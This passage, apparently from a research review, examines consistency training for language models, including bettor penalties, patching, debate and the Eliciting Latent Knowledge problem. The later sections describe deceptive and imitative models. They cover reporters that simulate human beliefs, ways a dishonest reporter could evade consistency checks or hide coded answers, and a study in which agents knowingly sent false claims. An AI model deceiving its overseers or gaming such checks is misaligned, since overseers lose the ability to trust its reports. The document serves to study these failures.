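| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
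| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every patch improved the relation it targeted, but the effect on other relations varied so much that Paleka and colleagues concluded there was no reliable gain on them or in accuracy. Patching on negation cut the profit there to a ninth but doubled it on the "but" and conditional relations, and the forecasts became less accurate.

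Repairing one relation can break another. Suppose the model gives 60% to A, 50% to B given A, and 30% to "A and B", which satisfies the conditional relation exactly. But it gives 50% instead of 70% to A and B not both happening. The negation patch then moves "A and B" from 30% to about 40%. If the other two forecasts don't change, their product is still 30%, so the conditional relation now fails, with a profit just over the 0.01 threshold.

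The patch in this example pulls a forecast towards 50%, and something similar may have happened across the benchmark. Three relations ("but" and the two conditional ones) fail when a model answers 50% to everything, and all three got worse under the negation patch. Five of the other seven got better. The remaining two, "and" and "and-or", got worse even though they hold when every answer is 50%, so a pull towards 50% can't be the whole explanation.

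The loss of accuracy is compatible with the fact that removing a contradiction always improves the Brier score for a question and its negation taken together, because Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions. Suppose the model gives 10% to an event that doesn't happen and 70% to its negation. Patching moves these to about 18% and 82%. The squared error on the negation falls from 0.09 to 0.03, but on the original question it rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If a model understands negated questions less well than plain ones, patching pulls its better answers toward its worse ones.

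Expected evidence was the exception, since patching on it improved all ten relations and the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the patch makes the forecast take relevant information into account, but they don't regard the result as clear evidence. Each round also adds three forecasts, so the benefit might come simply from averaging more estimates. They suggest a comparison with a model that reasons about the same related questions before answering, which would help settle this.

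### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained the model itself, in a single-author preprint from September 2026 on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The training penalises the profit that a bettor could guarantee from two kinds of contradiction. For a statement and its negation, the profit is

|Pr(A) + Pr(not A) − 1| / 2

For the same statement posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, the profit per unit staked is half the difference between the two probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar's measurements also use profit per unit staked.

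The choice of formats came from an earlier measurement. Instruction-tuned models contradicted themselves little within one format, but a bettor who exploited inconsistencies between the two formats could earn 0.15 on average from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.064 from Qwen2.5-7B.

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct four times on real-world facts alone and four times on the same facts plus the betting penalty. The held-out relations were conjunction ("and") and transitivity (for example, if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C).

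The penalty reduced negation incoherence about a hundredfold compared with training on facts alone. But half of the runs with the penalty collapsed, and their accuracy on questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. The collapsed models avoided the penalty by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

The second experiment added a calibration term, equal to half the Brier score of the model's answers on statements whose truth is known and on their negations. The term doesn't apply to statements about fictional people, because 50% is an honest answer for those. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the betting penalty from 1 to 0.3 and did ten runs of each kind. The table gives averages over runs, with incoherence measured as guaranteed profit.

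| | Before training | Facts only (4 runs) | Facts and bettor (4 runs) | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts, bettor and calibration (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, trained | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, trained | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, held out | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Conjunction, held out | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 | – | – |
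| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains | 72% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs with calibration were stable, one got clearly worse, and one narrowly missed the required accuracy on chains. Four more runs with the penalty restored to full weight also did well, so the lighter penalty wasn't what prevented the collapse. The calibration term may not explain all of the improvement, because in the second experiment Dragonevskiy also began to check each model every 200 steps and keep the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence, which would discard some collapsed versions.

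A later experiment separated the effects of the calibration term and the bettor. Calibration alone reduced negation incoherence from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bettor reduced it to 0.0015. Calibration alone did not improve coherence between formats, so the whole improvement there came from the bettor.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact bettor with a small network that had to learn which bets pay. The network chose among four genuine bets and four decoys, which could never guarantee a profit, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, and the language model became about as coherent as it did with the exact bettor.

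### A prediction that half failed

Dragonevskiy ranks relations by how many statements a bettor needs in order to exploit them. Negation and agreement between formats need two, while conjunction and transitivity need three. The paper's theory predicts that training against two-statement bets should improve coherence on new examples of two-statement relations, but not on three-statement relations.

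Coherence on conjunction changed by no more than noise, as predicted. But in every run, models trained with the bettor were more coherent on transitivity than models trained on facts alone, which did not fit the prediction. Dragonevskiy's explanation is that coherence spreads through shared vocabulary. Training on negations of "A is older than B" affects how the model uses "older than", and the same words appear in the transitivity questions. A direct test would measure transitivity with comparison words that never appeared in training.

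The gain on transitivity is also modest, because the model had almost no transitivity incoherence to begin with (0.004). Training on facts alone raised this to 0.020, and in the first experiment the bettor mostly prevented that increase. Incoherence fell below its starting value only in the second experiment, to 0.0015. The training in that experiment included the calibration term, and the experiment that separated the effects of calibration and the bettor did so only for the trained relations. So the correct answers used in the calibration term might be responsible for the improvement.

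Transitivity is also easy to satisfy. If a model gives 60% to "A is older than B" and 60% to "B is older than C", it can give as little as 20% to "A is older than C", the amount by which the first two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

The coherence also depended slightly on wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, with six runs of each kind. Negation and format incoherence fell again, and accuracy on facts rose from 77.6% to 82.2%. The training used a Russian phrase meaning "it is not the case that" for negation. When the test used one meaning "it is false that", incoherence was 0.0052. That is far below the 0.126 of models without the bettor, but hundreds of times higher than the almost exactly zero incoherence on the trained phrase. The gain evidently extended beyond the trained phrase, though part of it depended on that wording.

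At 7 billion parameters the training was less stable. Negation incoherence fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. A lighter betting penalty or a stronger calibration term prevented this in four further runs.

A more basic problem with the measure is that extreme answers easily satisfy relations such as paraphrase and transitivity, even when the model has no basis for its confidence. Even before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had a median incoherence of about 0.0001 within a format, but at least nine in ten of its answers were above about 95% or below 5%. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones, as a well-informed model should be. Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models may look more coherent partly because they are more overconfident.

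### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that changed the words, the logical form or the relation.

| Study | What the researchers optimised | Held-out test | Coherence on the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Negation, by patching | Nine other relations | Four better, five worse | Worse |
| Paleka and colleagues | Expected evidence, by patching | Nine other relations | All better | Better |
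| Dragonevskiy | Negation and agreement between formats, with correct answers | Transitivity and conjunction | Transitivity better, conjunction unchanged | About the same |
| Jiang and Zhai | Correct answers and agreement, by supervised training | New ordering words | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Jiang and Zhai | Correct answers and agreement, by reinforcement learning | New ordering words | Better, except on long lists | Better |
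| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers, with logic diagrams | New logical forms | Better than without diagrams | Slightly better |

Patching moves an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent set. It can only recombine answers that the model already gives, while training can change how the model arrives at them. In Dragonevskiy's comparison, patching raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of negated statements but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, whereas training with the bettor and calibration kept accuracy on facts slightly above the control. The difference between patching and training doesn't explain all the results, since patching on expected evidence helped everywhere, and supervised training on ordering words changed the model's weights but had no effect on new words.

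Reinforcement learning isn't the deciding factor either. It beat supervised training in Jiang and Zhai's experiments, but they used different data and budgets for the two, and they warn against ranking the methods from these results. Without diagrams, Liu and colleagues' models were less consistent after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Their reward lacked Jiang and Zhai's bonus for agreement, which might explain the difference.

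Model size explains little about whether coherence spreads. Dragonevskiy found that it spread to transitivity in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues found that even models with two or three layers can apply a reversal rule to new people once they have seen enough examples. Larger models may have less to gain. Some newer ones become much more coherent without consistency training if they reason before answering. Gu and Chen found that reasoning first raised the share of problems that GPT-5.4-mini got right in every version from 60.3% to 85.4%. None of the transfer experiments trained a model near the current frontier, so nobody knows how coherence would spread in one after consistency training.

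How closely the relations are connected probably matters more. Agreement on negations puts no logical limit on the probability of "A and B", so a model can be perfectly consistent on negations and still get conjunctions badly wrong. Expected evidence involves conditional forecasts, and patching on it improved both conditional relations. Shared vocabulary could similarly connect transitivity to the training. But conjunction questions presumably shared vocabulary with the training too, and consistency on them didn't improve, so shared vocabulary is not always enough.

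The most important difference may be whether the training data included correct answers. It did in every experiment where training a model's weights made it more coherent on new words, forms or relations. Correct answers weren't sufficient, because Jiang and Zhai's supervised models were trained on them too and didn't show this gain. But none of these experiments found that training on agreement alone made coherence spread to a different relation. The closest is the expected-evidence patch, which used no correct answers but also didn't change the model's weights.

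## Whether the truth is the easiest answer to keep consistent

Some researchers hope that consistency training would favour the truth if the checks were demanding enough. A model that gives a false answer has to make its answers to many related questions fit it, whereas a model that reports what it already represents can skip this work. If the extra work is substantial and training tends to find solutions that require less of it, then enough checks should produce honest answers. Coherent false accounts would still be possible, but training would rarely arrive at one.

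### Lies in a debate

The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. The proposal is based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The other debater, who claims the animal is a dog, has to say the green patch is a blade of grass, but then there should also be green just above or below it. Each lie requires another, until the two disagree about a single pixel and the honest debater reveals it.

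Irving and his co-authors also measured how much less often a liar wins when it has to stick to one story. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier trained to guess digits from a few pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the honest program won 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its digit at the start. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%.

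This is good evidence that having to be consistent makes lying harder, but some lies still worked. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest one couldn't expose the lie by showing the judge a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could detect dishonest models, assuming that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true, and cite the debate paper by Irving and colleagues for this. But in a debate an opponent looks for flaws, while consistency training usually checks a fixed list of relations. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters could be rewarded for seeming honest, they might collude on lies that sound consistent. A single model rewarded for agreeing with itself is closer to this case than to a debate.

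Even an opponent who challenges the answers may not make the truth easier to defend than a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer in some debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that the opponent can locate only by guessing.

### What a false account costs

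A model has to keep a false account consistent only where someone checks it. If a developer trains only for consistency across negations and paraphrases, maintaining a false claim that a drug is safe takes almost no effort. If the developer adds the conditional relations, the model must also adjust its forecasts for the drug's trial and approval. How hard it is to keep the false claim consistent therefore depends on how many relations the developer thinks to include.

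Consistency takes effort even for an honest model, because its sincere mistakes contradict each other. The chess engine Leela, for example, has no incentive to give false evaluations, yet its evaluations are inconsistent. The truth may be easier to keep consistent than an elaborate lie, but it isn't easier than every falsehood, because some false accounts are much simpler than the truth. One such account treats every event as an independent coin toss.

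A false answer also becomes easier to keep consistent as a model becomes more capable. Working out what else would be true if an unsafe drug were safe is ordinary hypothetical reasoning, which a model needs for planning and fiction anyway. As the model gets better at this, the advantage of honesty shrinks, and other pressures in training could then outweigh it.

Some evidence suggests that dishonesty is less stable than honesty in existing models. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families to choose between an honest and a deceptive option. In one case, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers then reworded the question, sampled the answer again, or added noise to the model's activations. All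 three changes reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones.

Part of this difference could reflect how rare the deceptive answers were. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of being honest, a deceptive answer would flip on 80% of new draws and an honest one on only 20%. But rarity can't easily explain another finding. When the researchers tracked the model's preferred answer from sentence to sentence as it reasoned, the deceptive stretches were shorter than the honest ones, even when the model finally chose deception.

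The study still only weakly supports the argument. It measured advice about moral dilemmas, and a model that recommends keeping quiet doesn't have to maintain a false account of anything. The researchers also didn't train the models for consistency, and such training might make deceptive answers more stable too.

### The diamond and the camera

Instead of inventing a false account, as the argument so far has assumed it must, a model could report what a human would believe, which is already largely coherent. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with an imaginary vault.

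An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a fake picture covers the camera. To predict the fake picture, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so the developers want to ask it whether the diamond is really there. They add a component called a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

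At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator finds what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases.

The human simulator takes its answers from people's understanding of the world, which they have already made mostly coherent, so it doesn't have to keep a lie consistent. Real people contradict themselves, but Christiano and his co-authors model the human as reasoning correctly from a limited understanding. A reporter that simulates such a person therefore gives answers that are all logically consistent with one another.

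The simulator may also be simpler than the translator. If the system represents the room as trillions of atoms, the translator needs a complicated rule for recognising a diamond among them, and the rule can grow as the system's concepts become less like ours. The simulator only needs a model of human reasoning, whose size stays the same. A penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator. A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse results the system has already computed. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could find training questions that make this advantage large enough.

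The counterexamples come from a search for any possible situation in which a method fails, so they don't show that failure is likely. But they do show that "training finds the easier solution" can be an argument against expecting a model to be honest, as well as for it.

### Comparing answers across many videos

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter for inconsistencies between its answers about different videos. The human simulator gives answers meant to be convincing about each video separately, so a pattern across many videos might reveal it.

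In their worked example, a robber tries to steal the diamond. The system normally has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that helps corrupt the camera. The system has learned that this feature raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people still think it is 1%.

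With the feature present, the diamond appears safe in about half of the predicted videos, where people would expect 2%. A person who sees a safe diamond considers two explanations equally likely: either the system stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera. One explanation is enough, so the person rarely believes both. Averaged over all videos with the feature, the reporters' answers look like this:

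| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Robber stopped | 25% | 1% |
| Both | under 1% | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 6% | about 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never happen together, although nothing in the vault connects them. A penalty on such strange correlations would favour the translator. Human beliefs that seem reasonable in each case can fit together badly across many cases, which gives honesty an advantage.

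A dishonest reporter could find these correlations first and adjust its answers to remove them. The right adjustment depends on where human expectations are wrong. Running the whole system on many more videos would reveal this, but would also use up the time that the simulator saves. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a model of intermediate size instead. If the human's model has size N, the intermediate one 2N and the full system 10¹² × N, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take a 500-millionth of the computation needed for one run of the full system.

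An intermediate model that small would presumably miss much of what the full system knows, so finer checks should still expose some of its mistakes. But the reporter doesn't have to win on consistency alone. Suppose training minimises

total penalty = λ × inconsistency + cost

where λ sets the weight of consistency. Say the translator has an inconsistency of 0.01 and a cost of 0.10, and the adjusted simulator has 0.03 and 0.01. With λ at 1, the simulator wins by 0.04 to 0.11. With λ at 10, the translator wins by 0.20 to 0.31.

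A developer might therefore choose a large λ, but that works only if the translator is more consistent than the simulator. The simulator's answers in the table are implausible but don't break any law of probability, so the penalty has to rely on human expectations about which things go together, and some of those expectations are wrong. If two events are connected for a reason nobody understands, an honest report of the connection looks suspicious and a simulated human's answer doesn't, so a larger λ makes the problem worse.

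Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They are less sure that cheating would be quick. They call their argument that it would be "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the honest reporter a large advantage.

### Proposals from the 2022 prize

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals after offering prizes for new solutions to ELK in early 2022. Several of the proposals used consistency in some form.

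One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might attempt ten thefts, putting a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the camera no longer catches the movement. The human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth attempt, while the translator answers "stolen" throughout. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the system stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to its internal state but a large change in what that state represents, so an honest reporter's answers would change sharply too.

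Another approach rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. A dishonest reporter could instead pass the second system useful information in code, by making up answers wherever people are unsure. Several proposals added consistency constraints so that the reporter couldn't invent each answer independently. The Alignment Research Center replied that some facts are barely connected to anything people can check. Events on the dark side of the moon are an extreme example, but whether someone has tampered with the camera can also be such a fact. The organisation still awarded these proposals prizes, because the counterexample needs the extra, pessimistic assumption that the reporter can easily hide a code in its answers about such facts.

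A third idea was to change the system's internal state until the reporter gives a different answer, rerun the later part of the computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. But a reporter could learn to recognise such changes and treat each one as a coded instruction, such as "the diamond is gone". It could then pass every consistency test by simulating how a human would answer if that were true.

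Requiring several separately trained reporters to agree does not help if training favours human simulators, because most of the reporters will then be human simulators and will agree with one another.

Other entrants hoped to keep a reporter honest by starting with a simple system, for which direct translation is easiest, and updating the reporter as the system gradually improves. At each step, making a small correction to an honest reporter should be easier than switching to a human simulator. This could fail if the system develops a completely new way of predicting the world, because the reporter would then need a new set of translation rules, and simulating a human might be easier for that part.

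All of these are thought experiments, so they can show that a guarantee fails but not what training would usually produce.

### A theorem about simulating the evaluator

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how events, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every change in circumstances. An agent is an evaluation simulator if it gives the answers that its evaluator, whether a person or an automatic process, believes.

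The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The second is that even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator. The second theorem doesn't give a probability for this.

For consistency training, the second theorem's key condition is that training favours neither the honest agent nor the simulator. A consistency penalty removes this condition if the two score differently, and developers can run the checks on questions the evaluator can't mark, where the two disagree. So the theorem doesn't rule out consistency training in general. It does apply when both agents pass all the checks equally well and nothing else in training favours either of them. This can happen when the checks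 test only logical relations, because the simulator's answers can be perfectly coherent.

### Mistaken, imitative and deceptive models

Suppose a model answers that the diamond is safe, and all its other answers fit this claim, but the diamond has been stolen. The model may be mistaken and have no representation of the theft. It may be imitative, representing the theft but giving the answer a person would believe. Or it may be deceptive, representing the theft and hiding it because the lie serves some goal. A consistency check gives the same result in all three cases, which need different remedies.

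A mistaken model needs better information or better reasoning, and training it to be more honest would not correct its answer. Friedl and colleagues compare it to a football referee who trusts his linesmen because they are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside, the referee honestly makes a false call.

Correct labels can interfere with honesty training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit when an earlier answer was false. The researchers selected hard questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to make admissions that were true but contradicted its apparent beliefs, the honesty mostly failed to carry over to other situations. Much of this carryover returned when the admissions matched its apparent beliefs instead of the truth. A developer who can't tell mistakes from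 lies may therefore teach a model to contradict its beliefs while trying to make it honest.

For an imitative model, the remedy is to make its answers depend on what it represents instead of on what its audience thinks. This is easiest if the model already answers honestly under some conditions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reproduces two proposals, one from a human researcher and one from an AI system, for training a model to stick to its own honest answers when a user pushes for something else. The human proposal cites an earlier test in which similar training raised a small Gemma model's score for avoiding sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62. However, Africa and Mani found that such training can make sycophancy worse when a model is sycophantic even without pressure. A thorough human simulator would have the same problem, since it gives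 a human's answer under all conditions and so has no honest answers to copy.

Consistency training may just make a deceptive model better at lying. A more direct remedy is to remove whatever the model gains from the lie, or to look for the truth in its internal state. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations. They expect this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

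A model can also move from deception to error while it reasons. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents in situations where honesty conflicted with confidentiality and with finishing a task. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and sent it anyway. Of these, 18 argued the doubt away before sending it, and 12 of the 18 ended up treating the claim as true. An agent that comes to accept its own false claim no longer has to keep what it says separate from what it believes. Training that penalises contradictions might encourage this, although the study didn't test it.

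Christiano and colleagues hope to distinguish honest from imitative reporters by the reason for their consistency. Both a direct translator and a human simulator would follow the rule that if the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it is very probably still there after 11. The translator's answers would follow it because the system itself connects the two facts, perhaps through a strong link between two of its neurons. The simulator would instead be searching for a story that a person would find consistent. In 2021 this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but they had not defined "reason" exactly or settled on a method for using reasons in training.

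## What passing a held-out check shows

When a model passes a check on a relation that was held out of training, the pass can't come from training on that relation. How much the pass shows depends on how far the test differed from the training and on what else could have produced the result.

### Four degrees of being held out

Suppose a developer trains a model on negation, equivalence and "and", using questions about elections. Equivalence extends the paraphrase relation to any two questions that must logically have the same answer. A test can depart from this training in four ways:

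| What is new in the test | Example | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Negation checks about football | Memorised answers to the training questions |
| The wording | "Will it fail to happen?" where the training used "Will it not happen?" | A habit tied to one phrase |
| The relation | Checks of the "or" relation | A separate habit for each trained relation |
| The relation, which also doesn't follow from the trained ones | Checks of the "but" relation: Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) | Answers that fit the trained relations and nothing more |

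Small overlaps with the training data can make a held-out test less new than it looks. Before testing a model on new ordering words, Jiang and Zhai excluded three pairs that shared a word with the training vocabulary. Nine of the twelve remaining pairs had no partial overlap with a trained phrase either. Agreement on those nine rose from 59.9% to 82.1%, almost as much as on all twelve, so leftover overlap explains little of the gain. Dragonevskiy removed test statements that appeared word for word in the training data, but the rest came from the same templates as the training data, so the tests had new content in familiar wording, apart from the one unfamiliar phrase for negation.

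New questions can also differ in subject, and a model's consistency can vary widely between subjects. Before any consistency training, Dragonevskiy used negation and paraphrase checks to measure how much a bettor could earn from Qwen2.5-7B's answers about different kinds of facts. The median profit was practically zero for capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5. A tester who asked only about capitals would have missed the model's contradictions about mountains.

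### Relations that follow from the trained ones

A relation can be absent from the training data and still follow from the relations that are there. Let A be "the trade bill passes this year" and B "the minister who wrote it resigns this year". Suppose the model gives 70% to A and 60% to B, and satisfies negation, equivalence and "and" exactly. Its answer to "A or B" then has little freedom:

1. By negation, the model gives 30% to "not A" and 40% to "not B".
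2. By the "and" relation, it gives between 0% and 30% to "not A and not B".
3. By De Morgan's law, "not A and not B" is equivalent to "not (A or B)", so that also gets between 0% and 30%.
4. By negation again, "A or B" gets between 70% and 100%.

The same steps work for any two probabilities, and give

max(Pr(A), Pr(B)) ≤ Pr(A or B) ≤ min(1, Pr(A) + Pr(B))

This is the "or" relation. A model that learned the three trained relations perfectly would pass every "or" check, even if all its answers were wrong.

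We can prove that a relation does not follow from the trained relations by finding one set of answers that satisfies them but violates it. The table gives such a set for each of the other seven relations in the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues.

| Relation | Follows from negation, equivalence and "and"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Or | Yes | The four steps above |
| Consequence | Yes | If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", which can't be more probable than B |
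| And-or | No | A 50%, B 50%, "A and B" 50%, "A or B" 90% |
| But | No | 50% to everything |
| Conditional | No | 50% to everything |
| Double conditional | No | 50% to everything |
| Expected evidence | No | A 50%, B 50%, "A given B" 90%, "A given not B" 90% |

Answering 50% to every question is a convenient first attempt at a counter-example, but it satisfies the and-or relation, so a tester who tried nothing else might wrongly conclude that the relation follows from the training.

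These are facts about probabilities, but real models don't always draw the logical consequences of what they have practised. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without logic diagrams, only on rules in their original "if A, then B" form, then tested it on the same rules rewritten with De Morgan's laws. The model changed its answer on 17.9% of problems after supervised training, and on 32.0% and 34.7% after two kinds of reinforcement learning. Small errors can also add up. If each of the four steps above is off by two percentage points, the probability of "A or B" can end up eight points below its proper minimum.

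A pass on "or" therefore shows that the model applies the trained relations to new combinations of questions. But it doesn't help distinguish a model with correct answers from one that has thoroughly learned only the trained relations. To tell them apart, the tester needs a relation like "but".

### The argument from a pass to correctness

The case for taking a held-out pass as evidence of correctness has four steps:

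1. The developer did not optimise the held-out relation.
2. The relation does not follow from those that the developer did optimise.
3. Answers that fit only the trained relations would usually break it.
4. A pass therefore counts against such fitting, and makes it more likely that the answers are correct.

#### Whether anyone optimised the relation

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an invented example to show why it matters whether a test was part of training. In the example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to a misaligned AI can make it pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, the AI will probably learn to pass whether or not it is aligned, so an AI that passes still has about a 10%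 chance of being aligned. If the developer runs the test only after training, then out of every 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

A developer may not know whether a model has been trained on a given consistency relation. Fluri et al. and Paleka et al. both published their code and data, so the relations, and even the test questions, may well be in later models' training text. Writing new questions protects against memorised answers, but Jiang and Zhai point out that a model could still be familiar with the program that generates the questions.

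A model can know a relation and still fail to obey it, because the tester asks each question in a separate session and the model has to give an answer that fits others it can't see. When Liu and colleagues included the rules for rewriting logical statements in the prompt, accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Neither model is near today's frontier, and a stronger one might make better use of the rules. A model that knew all ten published relations could also satisfy them by treating every event as a coin toss, which requires no coordination between sessions.

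The software around a model can also enforce a relation without training. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that compares a model's verdicts on a statement and its negation and corrects them when they are inconsistent. If a developer deployed such a program, negation checks would test the program instead of the model, even though negation had played no part in training.

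*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* responds to the example of the saved test by arguing that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for the real goal, which blurs the line between training and testing. Similarly, training on correct answers indirectly rewards every consistency relation, because correct answers satisfy them all. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the model earns the reward by being right. Training on human approval is a bigger problem, because people may reward answers that only sound consistent.

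#### Whether the trained relations leave room for failure

Even if a relation doesn't follow from the trained ones in general, a model's particular answers can make it almost impossible to break. Suppose the model gives 99% to A and 98% to B. The trained relations then keep "A or B" between 99% and 100%, and "B but not A" between 0% and 1%. The "but" relation can be off by at most one percentage point, so the model will pass without being trained on it.

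This is a practical problem because some models answer nearly every question with extreme confidence. A tester can avoid it by calculating the largest possible gap in the held-out relation given the model's other answers, and leaving out groups where that gap is tiny. If the model puts both A and B at 50%, for example, the gap can be as large as 50 points.

#### Whether fitted answers would fail

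A model can pass a held-out check by luck even when the trained relations leave a lot of room to fail. When A and B are both at 50%, those relations allow "A or B" to be anywhere from 50% to 100% and "B but not A" anywhere from 0% to 50%. They also imply that "A or B" is at most the sum of A and "B but not A", while the held-out check tests whether it equals that sum. If all the combinations the trained relations allow were equally likely, the model would come within five points of equality 19% of the time.

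Real models don't choose among combinations at random, and there are reasons to expect both more and fewer passes than random choice would give. Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect failures. Suppose a collection of texts is evenly split between asserting and denying a claim, but 70% of the formal texts assert it and only 30% of the informal ones do. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% when the question is formal and 30% when it is informal. If these probabilities are used as prices, a bettor who buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7 earns 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. Ordinary training never compares the two answers, so more data or a larger model won't remove the contradiction.

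On the other hand, some experiments found that coherence spread to relations the developer had not trained, and an uninformative strategy, such as giving the same answer to every question, can pass a check automatically. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 lists of facts about 2,048 people and asked each yes-or-no question in an original and a reworded version. With little reasoning, the model's two answers agreed 82.5% of the time, but it got 64.5% of the original questions and 53.0% of the reworded ones right. With much more reasoning, it got 94.0% and 65.0% right, but its answers agreed 67.0% of the time. A tester who looked only at agreement would have preferred the less accurate setting, where agreement was high mostly because the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

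Researchers therefore need to measure how often fitted answers pass, rather than assume a rate. They could train models on the chosen relations with deliberately wrong answers, then count how often the models pass the held-out relation.

#### Whether a pass points to truth

If all of this holds, a pass is evidence that the model's answers are coherent beyond the relations it was trained on, but answers with this wider coherence can still be false.

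Jiang and Zhai found that a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from if-then rules about invented words, and wrote the rules in two ways. Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers 82.0% of the time, but both answers were wrong in about a third of those cases. In another experiment, they switched off selected components of Qwen3-8B. Agreement between its answers to two versions of an ordering question rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original version and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the other.

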